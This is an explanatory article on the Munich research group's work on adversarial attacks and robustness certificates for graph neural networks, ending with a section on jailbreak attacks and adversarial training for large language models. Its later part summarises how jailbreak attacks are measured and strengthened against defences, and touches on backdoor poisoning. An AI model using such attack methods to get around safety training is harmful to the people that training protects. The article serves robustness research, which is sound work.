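# Stephan Günnemann's students and colleagues: their influence on graph robustness and language-model safety

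## The Munich group and its first attacks on graph neural networks, 2015–2019

Stephan Günnemann is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he leads the Data Analytics and Machine Learning group. Much of the group's work is on graphs, which are data made up of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as papers and their citations, or people and their friendships. In 2018 its members showed that an attacker who changes a few links can cause neural networks that work on such data to make wrong predictions. They then looked for mathematical guarantees of robustness to such changes, and from 2023 some of them turned to the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

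Günnemann took his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University in 2012 and then worked at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015, according to his biography at the Technical University of Munich, he set up a research group there under the Emmy Noether programme, the German Research Foundation's (DFG) scheme for early-career scientists. He became a professor in Munich in 2016. Robustness at first meant resistance to noise. In 2017 Aleksandar Bojchevski, Yves Matkovic and Günnemann published a method for finding clusters in a graph when some of its edges are wrong, and in 2018 Bojchevski and Günnemann published one for graphs that contain anomalies. The DFG's record of the project, *Robust Data Mining of Large-Scale Attributed Graphs*, lists this work alongside the first attacks. An attack is in a sense the worst case of noise, because the attacker chooses the false edges that do the most harm.

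The group's doctoral students included Bojchevski, Daniel Zügner, Johannes Gasteiger (who published as Johannes Klicpera in these years), Simon Geisler and Bertrand Charpentier. The Technical University of Munich lists all five among the group's alumni. Two of their dissertations were on robustness in graph learning: Bojchevski's *Machine Learning on Graphs in the Presence of Noise and Adversaries* (2020) and Zügner's *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Leo Schwinn, who contributed to the later work on language models, took his doctorate elsewhere and joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher.

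### Node classification and where it is weak

Most of the early attacks concern node classification, the task of predicting the class of each node in a graph when only some of the classes are known. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a list of the words in its abstract, and its class is its topic. In a social network, the nodes are accounts, and the classes might be "spammer" and "genuine user".

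A graph neural network (GNN) makes such a prediction by combining a node's data with the data of the nodes it is linked to. The Munich papers mostly attack one design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling published in 2017. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else, and let $X$ hold the nodes' features (in the citation network, their words). Each layer of the network computes

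$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat A\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2},$$

starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that its own data count too. $\tilde D$ holds the number of links each node has, and dividing by the square roots of these numbers stops well-connected nodes from swamping the rest. A layer is therefore a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, followed by a learned transformation. With the usual two layers, a prediction depends on everything up to two steps away.

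A simplified model shows how false links can change a prediction. Every node has a score, +1 for class A or −1 for class B, and the model predicts a node's class from the sign of the average over the node and its neighbours. If a node and its three neighbours all score +1, an attacker who links the node to $k$ nodes scoring −1 moves the average to $(4-k)/(4+k)$. This is zero at $k=4$ and −1/9 at $k=5$, so five false links flip the prediction without changing the node's own data or existing links. A node with 40 neighbours starts with 41 positive scores, so five false links only lower its average to 36/46, or about 0.78, and the attacker needs 42 to flip the prediction. In general, a node with $d$ neighbours requires $d+2$ false links. A real GCN weights neighbours unequally, giving a new neighbour with few links more influence than one with many, so an attacker who picks well may need fewer.

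An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input or training data that causes the model to make mistakes. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model whose weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before the model trains on them. The attacker's budget is the number of changes allowed. Attacks on image models are usually evasion attacks. The two types are harder to separate on graphs, because the nodes with unknown classes are in the same graph as the labelled ones, and the classifier is normally trained on the whole graph. An attack that stops working once the model is retrained is therefore of little practical use, so the attacker has to predict how the changes will affect training.

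### Nettack

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented Nettack, an attack that still works after the model is retrained. The paper won the Best Research Paper award at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, that August.

The attacker wants to change the predicted class of a target node and controls a set of attacker nodes. The attacker can add or delete only edges that touch an attacker node, and can edit only the features of attacker nodes. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an "influencer" attack, the attacker controls other nodes but not the target. For example, a fraudster might use several hijacked accounts to make another account look honest.

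Write $p_b(G,\theta)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$, running on the graph $G$, gives to class $b$ at the target, and let $a$ be the target's original class. The attacker looks for a changed graph $G'$ within the budget that maximises

$$\log \frac{\max_{b\neq a}\, p_b(G',\theta')}{p_a(G',\theta')}, \qquad \text{where } \theta' \text{ minimises the training error on } G'.$$

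The fraction measures how far the best wrong class leads the old one. It is hard to optimise because it depends on $\theta'$, the weights that the network learns on the changed graph. One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another, and judging a single candidate edge exactly would require retraining the network. An edge is also either present or absent, so an attack cannot make the small continuous adjustments that work well on pixels.

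Zügner and colleagues avoid this by using a simpler model in place of the network. Dropping $\sigma$ from a two-layer GCN merges its two weight matrices into one, $W$, and the class scores become $\hat A^2 X W$. The attacker trains this linear model once, on the clean graph, and keeps $W$ fixed. Calculating an edge's effect on the target then requires only arithmetic on one row of $\hat A^2$, and the three researchers derive a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time.

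They also wanted the changes to pass unnoticed. Anyone can compare two photographs by eye, but a graph with thousands of nodes offers nothing to look at, so they chose a statistical test. A node's degree is the number of its links. In many real networks the degrees roughly follow a power law, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, with many poorly connected nodes and a few very well connected ones. The test fits $\alpha$ to the original graph's degrees, to the changed graph's, and to both pooled, and compares the log-likelihoods $\ell$:

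$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(\text{original}) + \ell(\text{changed}) - \ell(\text{pooled})\right].$$

A value of $\Lambda$ near zero means that one power law describes both graphs about as well as two separate ones. Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004, whereas a 5% significance test would allow values up to about 3.84. Two samples from the same power law would exceed Nettack's threshold 95% of the time. A separate rule for features lets the attacker add a word to a paper only if the word already occurs elsewhere together with enough of that paper's words. Without this rule, the algorithm added "david" to papers on neural networks, although none of them had contained the word.

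The algorithm then runs a greedy search. At each step it lists the edge and feature changes that pass the tests, scores each one with the stand-in model, and makes the highest-scoring change, repeating until the budget runs out. It never revisits a choice, so it can miss a combination that would have worked better, but its running time grows only linearly with the number of changes. After the search ends, the researchers train a real network on the altered graph to see whether it gets the target wrong.

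Their tests used two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers, 7,981 edges) and Citeseer (2,110 papers, 3,757 edges), and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 American political blogs with 16,714 edges. A fifth of the nodes had labels. In each of five random splits, they attacked 40 nodes that the stand-in model had classified correctly: the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and twenty chosen at random. Each attack could make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, the same number the toy model requires. For a node of average degree, that is about 8 changes on Cora-ML and 29 on PolBlogs. On the stand-in model itself, about three changes were enough on Cora-ML.

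The table below shows the percentage of target nodes that each model still classified correctly after training on the altered graphs. The attacker never used these models. Column Networks are another kind of GNN. DeepWalk ignores node features and learns a vector for each node from random walks through the graph, and a simple classifier then predicts the classes from those vectors. "Random links" join the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes.

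| Model | Graph | Clean | Random links | Nettack, influencer | Nettack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora-ML | 90 | 61 | 67 | 1 |
| GCN | Citeseer | 88 | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| GCN | PolBlogs | 93 | 36 | 86 | 6 |
| Column Network | Cora-ML | 84 | 52 | 68 | 17 |
| Column Network | Citeseer | 76 | 52 | 54 | 20 |
| Column Network | PolBlogs | 92 | 56 | 62 | 47 |
| DeepWalk | Cora-ML | 82 | 46 | 59 | 2 |
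| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 71 | 38 | 48 | 1 |
| DeepWalk | PolBlogs | 63 | 30 | 91 | 6 |

The direct attack almost always succeeds against the GCN, and it also works against DeepWalk, which has no graph convolutions. Column Networks resist it better, especially on PolBlogs. These results are for single nodes attacked individually, each with its own altered graph, so the 1% in the first row does not mean that the network's accuracy on Cora-ML as a whole fell to 1%. Random links alone remove a third of the GCN's correct answers on Cora-ML and well over half on PolBlogs, much as the toy model suggests. The difference between that column and the last one shows how much Nettack adds. The influencer attack, which worked through five random neighbours of the target, is much weaker. DeepWalk's score of 91% on PolBlogs after that attack, against 63% on the clean graph, is odd and suggests noise or a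 mistake in one of the two numbers.

High degree gave little protection. Only 0.3% of targets with one to five links kept their correct class, compared with 5% of those with more than a hundred. But the attack budget grew with the target's degree, so a node with more than a hundred links faced a hundred or more changes. The toy comparison suggests that it would have been far safer at a fixed budget of five. Attackers also need less information than the main tests assumed. A direct attack still did serious damage when the attacker could see only the tenth of Cora-ML nearest to the target, whereas an influencer attack needed about three quarters of the graph.

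### Lowering accuracy across a whole graph

Nettack targets one prediction at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) looked for one set of changes to the graph that would make a classifier less accurate overall. Nettack kept the stand-in model's weights fixed while choosing changes, but the new method accounted for their effect on training by computing gradients through the training process.

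The idea comes from meta-learning, where researchers tune a hyperparameter (a setting, such as the learning rate, that an engineer normally fixes before training begins) by calculating how the trained model's error depends on it. Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph as the hyperparameter and tune it in the harmful direction. One step of ordinary training is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} L_{train}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big),$$

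where $f_{\theta_t}(A,X)$ stands for the network's predictions, $L_{train}$ for its error on the labelled nodes and $\alpha$ now for the learning rate. The edges in $A$ enter every such step, so the final weights $\theta_T$ are a function of $A$, and one can differentiate the final error with respect to each entry of $A$ by going back through all the steps (100 of them in these experiments). The result, the meta-gradient, estimates for every pair of nodes how the error after training would respond if the link between them changed. For a pair that already has an edge the sign flips, since removal is the only option. The algorithm then makes the single change with the highest score, trains the stand-in model again from a random start, and repeats.

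The attacker does not know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes and so cannot measure the error there directly. The best variant overall, Meta-Self, has a model guess those classes first and then pushes the predictions after training away from the guesses. The rule on degrees carries over from Nettack. For a GCN that trains on the altered graph, the percentage of unlabelled nodes with a wrong prediction rose as follows:

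| Graph | Clean | 1% of edges changed | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 |

Changing 1% of the edges barely affects the error on the citation networks. Changing 5%, or about 400 edges on Cora-ML, raises the error there by about eight percentage points (48% in relative terms) and more than triples it on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, changing 5% makes both the GCN and the Column Network perform worse than a logistic regression that uses only the words, not the citations.

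A further experiment showed that the attack does most of its damage through training. On Cora-ML with a quarter of the edges changed, a GCN trained on the clean graph scored 83% on the poisoned graph, against 85% on the clean one. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph scored only 52%, even on the clean graph. This makes it a poisoning attack in a stronger sense than Nettack, whose changes worked whether the model was trained before or after they were made.

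It remained unclear why these particular edges are so harmful. About 80% of the changes were insertions, most of them between nodes of different classes, which fits the toy model. But a simple rule that uses the true class of every node to delete links within classes and add links between them raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0% at the same budget. The chosen edges also did not stand out clearly by degree or position in the graph, which makes them harder to filter out.

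The memory the method needs grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. They also report that the attack still works when the attacker sees only 30% of the nodes, though the effect varied by dataset. With 10% of the edges changed, the GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer, which is within the margin of error.

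In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) attacked methods such as DeepWalk that learn node vectors without labels. Random walks give an attacker no gradient to follow, so they used an earlier finding that DeepWalk amounts to factorising a matrix and that its error can be calculated from the matrix's singular values. With perturbation theory, they estimated how a single edge shifts those values without recomputing them. Adding 6% more edges to PolBlogs cut classification performance by more than 23%. On Cora, a targeted version with a budget of the node's degree plus three caused 77.89% of nodes on average to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random changes.

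### Who was first

Zügner and colleagues describe their Nettack paper as the first study of adversarial attacks on attributed graphs, meaning graphs whose nodes carry features. In the same summer, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Ant Financial and Tsinghua University published another attack on graph neural networks in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Zügner and colleagues call it "the second approach" and say it came out after Nettack was published, while Dai and colleagues say that the Munich researchers worked on the problem "in parallel to our work". The dates are consistent with both descriptions. The Technical University of Munich announced on 6 May 2018 that KDD had accepted the Nettack paper, and on 11 May that another of the group's papers would appear at ICML, which also accepted the paper by Dai and colleagues. The two conferences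 seem to have settled their programmes within days of each other, and neither team can have built on the other's finished work. Munich published slightly earlier, but it makes more sense to credit both teams with the discovery.

The methods have little in common. Dai and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program picks an edge by choosing one endpoint and then the other, which avoids scoring every possible pair. It receives +1 if the classifier is then wrong and −1 otherwise. It needs only the labels that the classifier outputs, and once trained it can attack new cases without querying the classifier. The attack is purely an evasion attack. In the node classification tests, the program could delete a single edge within two steps of the target. This reduced the GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2% on Cora and from 88.67% to 85.43% on a financial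 network of 2.4 million nodes, far larger than any network in the Munich experiments. Trying every possible deletion would have reduced accuracy on Cora only to 70.7%, so the learned attack was close to the best available.

Zügner and Günnemann later wrote that Dai and colleagues only delete edges. That is true of the node tests, but Dai and colleagues' method can also add edges, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), and it did so in their experiments on classifying whole graphs. The Munich group has a stronger claim to being first on poisoning, which Dai and colleagues did not attempt, but only for neural networks on graphs. The Nettack paper cites 2013 work by Mohamad Ali Torkamani and Daniel Lowd, who had considered adversarial noise in the features of linked data for an older type of model.

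Dai and colleagues deliberately limited the attacker to a single deletion. They found that with two, an exhaustive search could reduce accuracy to 60% or lower, but they worried that on such sparse graphs two deletions might change the node's true class, in which case a changed prediction would be correct. Nettack's budget of degree plus two lets an attacker replace all of a node's neighbours, and its test on degrees ignores the new neighbours' classes. Later critics of "unnoticeable" changes raised this problem.

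## Guarantees for graph models and the retesting of defences, 2019–2026

Nettack and the meta-learning attack showed that a few false links can mislead a graph neural network. A network that withstands both attacks may still fail against a third, because a graph with 2,000 nodes has more than $10^{29}$ ways to change five links, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a prediction. Attacks and certificates therefore give upper and lower bounds on the smallest change that alters the prediction. If an attack succeeds with eight changed links and a certificate covers three, that change involves between four and eight links.

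### The first two certificates

The group published two certificates for node classification in 2019, one for changes to node features and one for changes to edges. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) addressed changes to node features. With standard training, they could certify only a few nodes and could prove that many others were not robust, even to a small number of changes. Their proposed training method raised robustness, in some cases fourfold.

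The method in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) deals with changed links. According to *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023), it covers models whose predictions are linear in personalised PageRank. Personalised PageRank is the share of time $\pi_u$ that a walker spends at each node $u$ if it starts at the target node, follows links at random, and at each step jumps back to the start with a fixed probability. The model first scores every node from its own features and then averages these scores with the weights $\pi_u$. Changing links alters only the weights, so the attacker tries to steer the walker towards nodes that score highly for the wrong class. This is a standard type of planning problem, which an algorithm called policy iteration solves in polynomial time if the budget limits the changes at each node separately.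 A single budget for the whole graph makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

### Randomized smoothing for sparse graphs

Both certificates depend on the inner workings of particular models. Randomized smoothing, which other researchers had developed mainly for images, needs only a model's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model $f$ on each, and takes the majority answer. If $\phi(x)$ is a random copy of the input $x$, the smoothed model is

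$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \Pr\big(f(\phi(x)) = y\big).$$

The obvious way to randomise a graph, flipping every pair of nodes with the same probability, fails because real graphs are sparse. A flip adds a link where there is none and deletes it where there is one. A graph of 2,000 nodes and 5,000 links has about 1,994,000 unlinked pairs, so flipping every pair with a probability of 1% deletes 50 real links and adds about 19,940 false ones on average. About four fifths of the links in each randomised copy are then false. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, by Bojchevski, Klicpera (now Gasteiger) and Günnemann (2020), gives a similar example in which a 1% flip probability would add about 28 random links to each node in Cora-ML, where the average node has only six.

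They solved this by using two probabilities, $p_+$ for adding a link and $p_-$ for deleting one. In the same graph of 2,000 nodes, setting $p_+$ to 0.01% and $p_-$ to 40% adds about 199 false links to each copy and removes 2,000 real ones. Each copy keeps 3,000 real links, so only about 6% of its links are false.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between copies of the original graph and copies of the attacked one. The simplest case is noise that only deletes links ($p_+ = 0$). Suppose the model gives class A on a share $q$ of the original graph's copies, and an attacker removes $r$ real links. By chance, a fraction $p_-^r$ of the original's copies have lost the same $r$ links, and these are distributed exactly like copies of the attacked graph. Even if every vote against class A came from them, class A would keep at least

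$$1 - \frac{1-q}{p_-^r}$$

of the vote after the attack. If the attacker instead adds $r$ links, only a fraction $p_-^r$ of the attacked graph's copies have lost all the false ones, and the proof can rely on no others. The guaranteed share is then $q\,p_-^r$. With $q = 0.99$ and $p_- = 0.8$, class A is certain to keep its majority after 17 deletions but after only three additions. More noise extends both guarantees if $q$ stays the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

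When $p_+$ is above zero, the calculation groups the random copies by how many of the attacker's changed pairs the noise has flipped. For $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions there are $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, regardless of the size of the graph. In an earlier certificate by Lee and colleagues (2019), the number of groups could grow with the square of the input's size, and the input for a graph is itself a table of all pairs of nodes. On ImageNet photographs, the new method took 2.5 milliseconds to compute the same guarantees that had taken Lee and colleagues four days, not counting the time to run the model on the copies.

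The next table compares methods for certifying a GCN against changes to node features, where each change adds or deletes a word. For each method, it gives the largest certified number of changes, averaged over nodes. The second method, by Levine and Feizi, randomly hides most of the entries instead of flipping them.

| Noise | Deletions covered | Additions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Add and delete at 10% (Lee and colleagues) | 2.03 | 2.03 |
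| Keep a random 20% of entries (Levine and Feizi) | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Add at 1%, delete at 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Add at 1%, delete at 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Delete at 80%, add none | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Changes to links were harder to certify than changes to features, and added links were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph models they tested was really robust, especially to changed links. Guarantees against deletions are still useful when an attacker has already added false links, because the clean graph is then the observed graph with those links removed. A certificate for that many deletions proves that the model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph.

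The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it covers only evasion. It is also statistical, because nobody can run the model on every possible copy. The researchers used a million random copies and a confidence level of 99%. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. But the method works with any GNN, can cover links and features together, and extends to classifying whole graphs, which previously had no certificate.

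### Certifying many nodes together

A certificate for one node assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on that node. Counting the nodes that pass this test understates the robustness of the whole set, because it allows a different altered graph for each node, whereas a real attacker must use the same graph against all of them. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2021), by Jan Schuchardt, Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, uses this constraint together with the locality of GNNs, meaning that a changed link affects only nearby predictions.

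Schuchardt and colleagues combine existing certificates for single nodes into a collective certificate, which guarantees how many predictions survive an attack but not which ones. Their method works with any network and any way of producing the individual certificates. For example, an attacker who can change six links may be able to flip the prediction for any one of ten distant nodes with as few as two changes close to it, so none of the ten has a certificate of its own. But if no change can affect two of them at once, the attacker can flip at most three, and at least seven predictions are safe. The gain depends on changes having local effects, so it is much smaller where one change can reach every node.

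### Attacks on very large graphs

Until 2021, nearly all of this work used graphs with a few thousand nodes. Gradient-based attacks stored a value for every pair of nodes, which took about 20 GB of memory even for PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. The largest graph in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) has 111 million nodes, and the table of pairs alone would take about 49 petabytes.

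Their attack works on one random block of node pairs at a time. It gives each pair a probability of being flipped, adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps, and scales them back whenever the expected number of flips exceeds the budget. It then replaces pairs whose probability has fallen to zero with new random ones, so promising pairs accumulate. Finally, it samples the actual changes from these probabilities. The extra memory depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible pairs. The method will miss some harmful links, but on small graphs it did about as well as an attack that considered every pair.

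Attacks on a whole graph usually tried to raise the average training error, which an attacker can do by making wrong predictions even more wrong. On large graphs with small attack budgets, much of the effort went into nodes the model already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues replaced this objective with one that concentrates on nodes near the boundary between two classes, which could double the strength of the attack on common datasets.

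They found that a graph's size did not protect it from attack. On a graph of 2.4 million products, they attacked all predictions at once, and changing about 2% of the links reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores links. On the graph of 111 million papers, they attacked single predictions, and a budget of link changes equal to a quarter of the target node's links was enough to flip the prediction for about 90% of the attacked nodes.

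The same work introduced a defence, the Soft Median. In an ordinary GNN, a few extreme false neighbours can shift the average far. The Soft Median gives less weight to neighbours far from the median, so an attacker must control about half of the neighbourhood to shift the result arbitrarily far. It cut the attacker's success on the paper graph from about 90% to 30%. On Cora-ML with 10% of the links changed, accuracy fell from 82% to 77% with the best version of the defence, and from 83% to 65% with a plain GCN. But the researchers had designed the Cora-ML attacks against the plain GCN and reused the altered graphs to test the defended models. They also attacked the defended models directly and stressed the importance of doing so.

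### The retest of published defences

An attack designed for an undefended model can fail against a defended one because it doesn't take the defence into account. An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence being tested, with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers on image models had learned in 2017 and 2018 that many apparently strong defences failed under adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, found that almost nobody had tested graph defences this way.

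They surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them by type, and chose seven for testing, including the group's own Soft Median, before running any experiments. One of the seven, Jaccard-GCN, deletes links between nodes whose features have little in common, because earlier attacks tended to join dissimilar nodes. An adaptive attacker, who knows this rule, adds only links that pass the filter. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN, which keeps only the broad pattern of the links. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML then fell below 24% with 2% of the links changed.

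The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer and covered evasion and poisoning attacks on single nodes and whole graphs. For whole-graph attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against attack budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores links, because below that accuracy discarding the graph is the better defence. For single nodes, they measured the whole area under the curve. Adaptive attacks produced scores 40% lower on average than the usual tests. Some of the remaining robustness could not be credited to the defences, since an undefended GCN is also somewhat robust. Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND, a training method that randomly hides features, and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers had reported.

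The researchers favoured the defences by retuning the defences' settings to make them more robust. However, they tested only seven of the 49 defences, used two small citation networks, and left out adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. The 40% is a minimum for those seven, because a better attack could only lower their scores further.

### Models that are too robust

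Certificates and attacks both assume that the correct answer stays the same when the graph changes, but a node's links are part of the evidence for its class. If an attacker replaces all the citations in a genetics paper with citations of papers on neural networks, a classifier may be right to change its answer. Dai and colleagues raised this concern in 2018.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) criticised the field's assumption, shared by their own group, that a small change to a graph leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the correct answer does change, a model that keeps its old prediction is too robust. They studied this with artificial graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, which draws features and links at random according to the nodes' classes. Because the rule that generates these graphs is known, researchers can calculate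 which class is most probable after any change, which they cannot do for real graphs.

The criticism also applies to the retest, whose largest budgets, at twice the target's degree, let an attacker replace a node's entire neighbourhood, as Nettack's budget does. Some of the changed predictions counted as successful attacks at those budgets may therefore be correct responses to new evidence. The criticism casts less doubt on results at small budgets, such as the collapse of SVD-GCN after changes to 2% of the links. A larger certificate does not always mean a better model, because a model that ignores links is perfectly robust to changes in them but usually less accurate for the same reason.

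### Certificates against poisoned training data

The group's strongest early attack did most of its damage when a model was trained on the altered data, but the certificates described so far assume the model is already trained. Robustness to such poisoning is harder to certify because every possible change to the training data produces a different model.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) solved this for false labels by using a result about very wide networks. As a network's layers grow towards infinite width, training it with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose best solution satisfies a known set of equations. The researchers combined those equations with a yes-or-no variable for each label the attacker might flip to form a single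 optimisation problem. Solving it finds the most harmful set of false labels without retraining for each set. The certificate is exact, so it fails only when a successful attack exists.

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested their certificate against label flipping on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes. For a GCN, the collective certificate guaranteed that about 86% of predictions on a sample of 50 nodes would survive one flipped label, 56% would survive two, and 47% would survive three. With four flipped labels, it still guaranteed more than 40% of predictions for every GNN in the comparison, whereas certifying each node separately guaranteed none. The guaranteed share hardly fell between about three and six flipped labels, and the researchers could not explain why. The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although it holds with high probability for sufficiently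 wide ones. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, which limits the method to graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer.

A related certificate covers backdoors, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the model errs when a chosen pattern appears in a later input. Gosch, Sabanayagam, Debarghya Ghoshdastidar and Günnemann published it in 2025 in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. It uses the same link to support vector machines but covers changes to node features, and its guarantees are neither exact nor collective. Outside the group, Rose and Oprea (2026) used randomized smoothing to certify models against backdoors in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They train on random samples of the data and add noise to features, labels and the test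 input. Their framework does not require an infinitely wide network, but it treats training examples as separate items rather than nodes in a graph, and it does not cover attackers who insert or delete examples.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues gave up exact guarantees to cover links as well as labels in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (ICML 2026). Their method divides the labels or links into separate parts, trains one network on each, and takes a majority vote. A false label, or an added or deleted link, can affect only one part and therefore only one vote. If 61 of 80 networks choose one class and 19 choose another, 20 such changes cannot reverse the result.

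This technique had worked on images, where training data are plentiful, but graphs have too few labels and links to divide. With 80 parts, a vote of GCNs on Cora-ML was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on everything. Dividing the links into more than about 50 parts left the nodes almost unconnected. Gosch and colleagues fill in each part using its own data. They spread the known labels along the links, add the network's most confident predictions as labels, and link nodes that probably share a class. Accuracy without an attack rose to around 80% when they divided the labels, 76% when they divided the links and 67% when they divided both.

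They discard any guarantee about links that falls below the accuracy of a model without links, since changing links cannot affect such a model. By this standard, they judge that an earlier link certificate by other researchers provides no useful guarantee. Their own method works only where linked nodes tend to share a class, and its guarantee covers the vote, not any single network. The label version runs on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, but the link version does not, because creating the extra links takes too much time and memory. The group had already run attacks on a graph more than 600 times the size of ogbn-arxiv in 2021.

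## From graphs to language models, 2023–2026

A prompt to a language model is a discrete input, as a graph is. An attacker can swap one token (a word or piece of a word) for another but cannot change a token by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20, so automatic searches often miss inputs that would work, and a defence tested only with such searches looks better than it is. The 2022 retest of graph defences had found the same problem. Schwinn, David Dobre, Günnemann and Gauthier Gidel cite that retest in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), an early paper in the group's turn to language models.

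These attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the unwanted answer. On image models without a defence, attackers with full access succeed almost every time. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automatic attacks on language models usually fall well short of 100% even without a defence, and that people still do better. Researchers working on images could check a test by letting the attack change the image without limit. If the attack still failed, something was wrong with the test. This check doesn't work for language models, because attacks on them may already use any text and the automatic ones still often fail. In *REINFORCE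 Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Geisler, Gasteiger, Günnemann and colleagues raised the success rate against one defence from 2% to 50%, which showed that earlier tests had overestimated its robustness.

Attacks on language models are also harder to score. A program can compare a graph model's prediction before and after an attack, but deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement.

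### Adversarial training on word vectors

The obstacle to adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) for language models was the amount of computation it required. R2D2, a method that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, searched for real text to train against, which took 2,570 passes through the model for each example. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, took 20 passes per example.

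A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that forms a vector. Xhonneux and colleagues saved the effort of searching for words by shifting these vectors slightly instead. Because the vectors are continuous, ten gradient steps are enough to find a damaging shift. Geisler's 2021 attack on large graphs used a similar technique, but it ended with real changes to links. The shifted vectors generally match no real word, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. The method is useful only if a model that resists these shifts also resists attacks written in real text.

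Let $x$ be a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful answer and $y$ a refusal, and let $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to $x$. The shift $\delta$ is the one that makes $\hat y$ most likely, within a limit $\epsilon$ on how far each vector may move. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

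The first term rewards refusing under attack and the second penalises the harmful answer. The last term covers ordinary conversations $u$, in which $y$ is a helpful reply. Without it, a model could score well by refusing everything. The researchers call this method CAT.

A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version $f_{\theta_0}$ and minimises

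$$\left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

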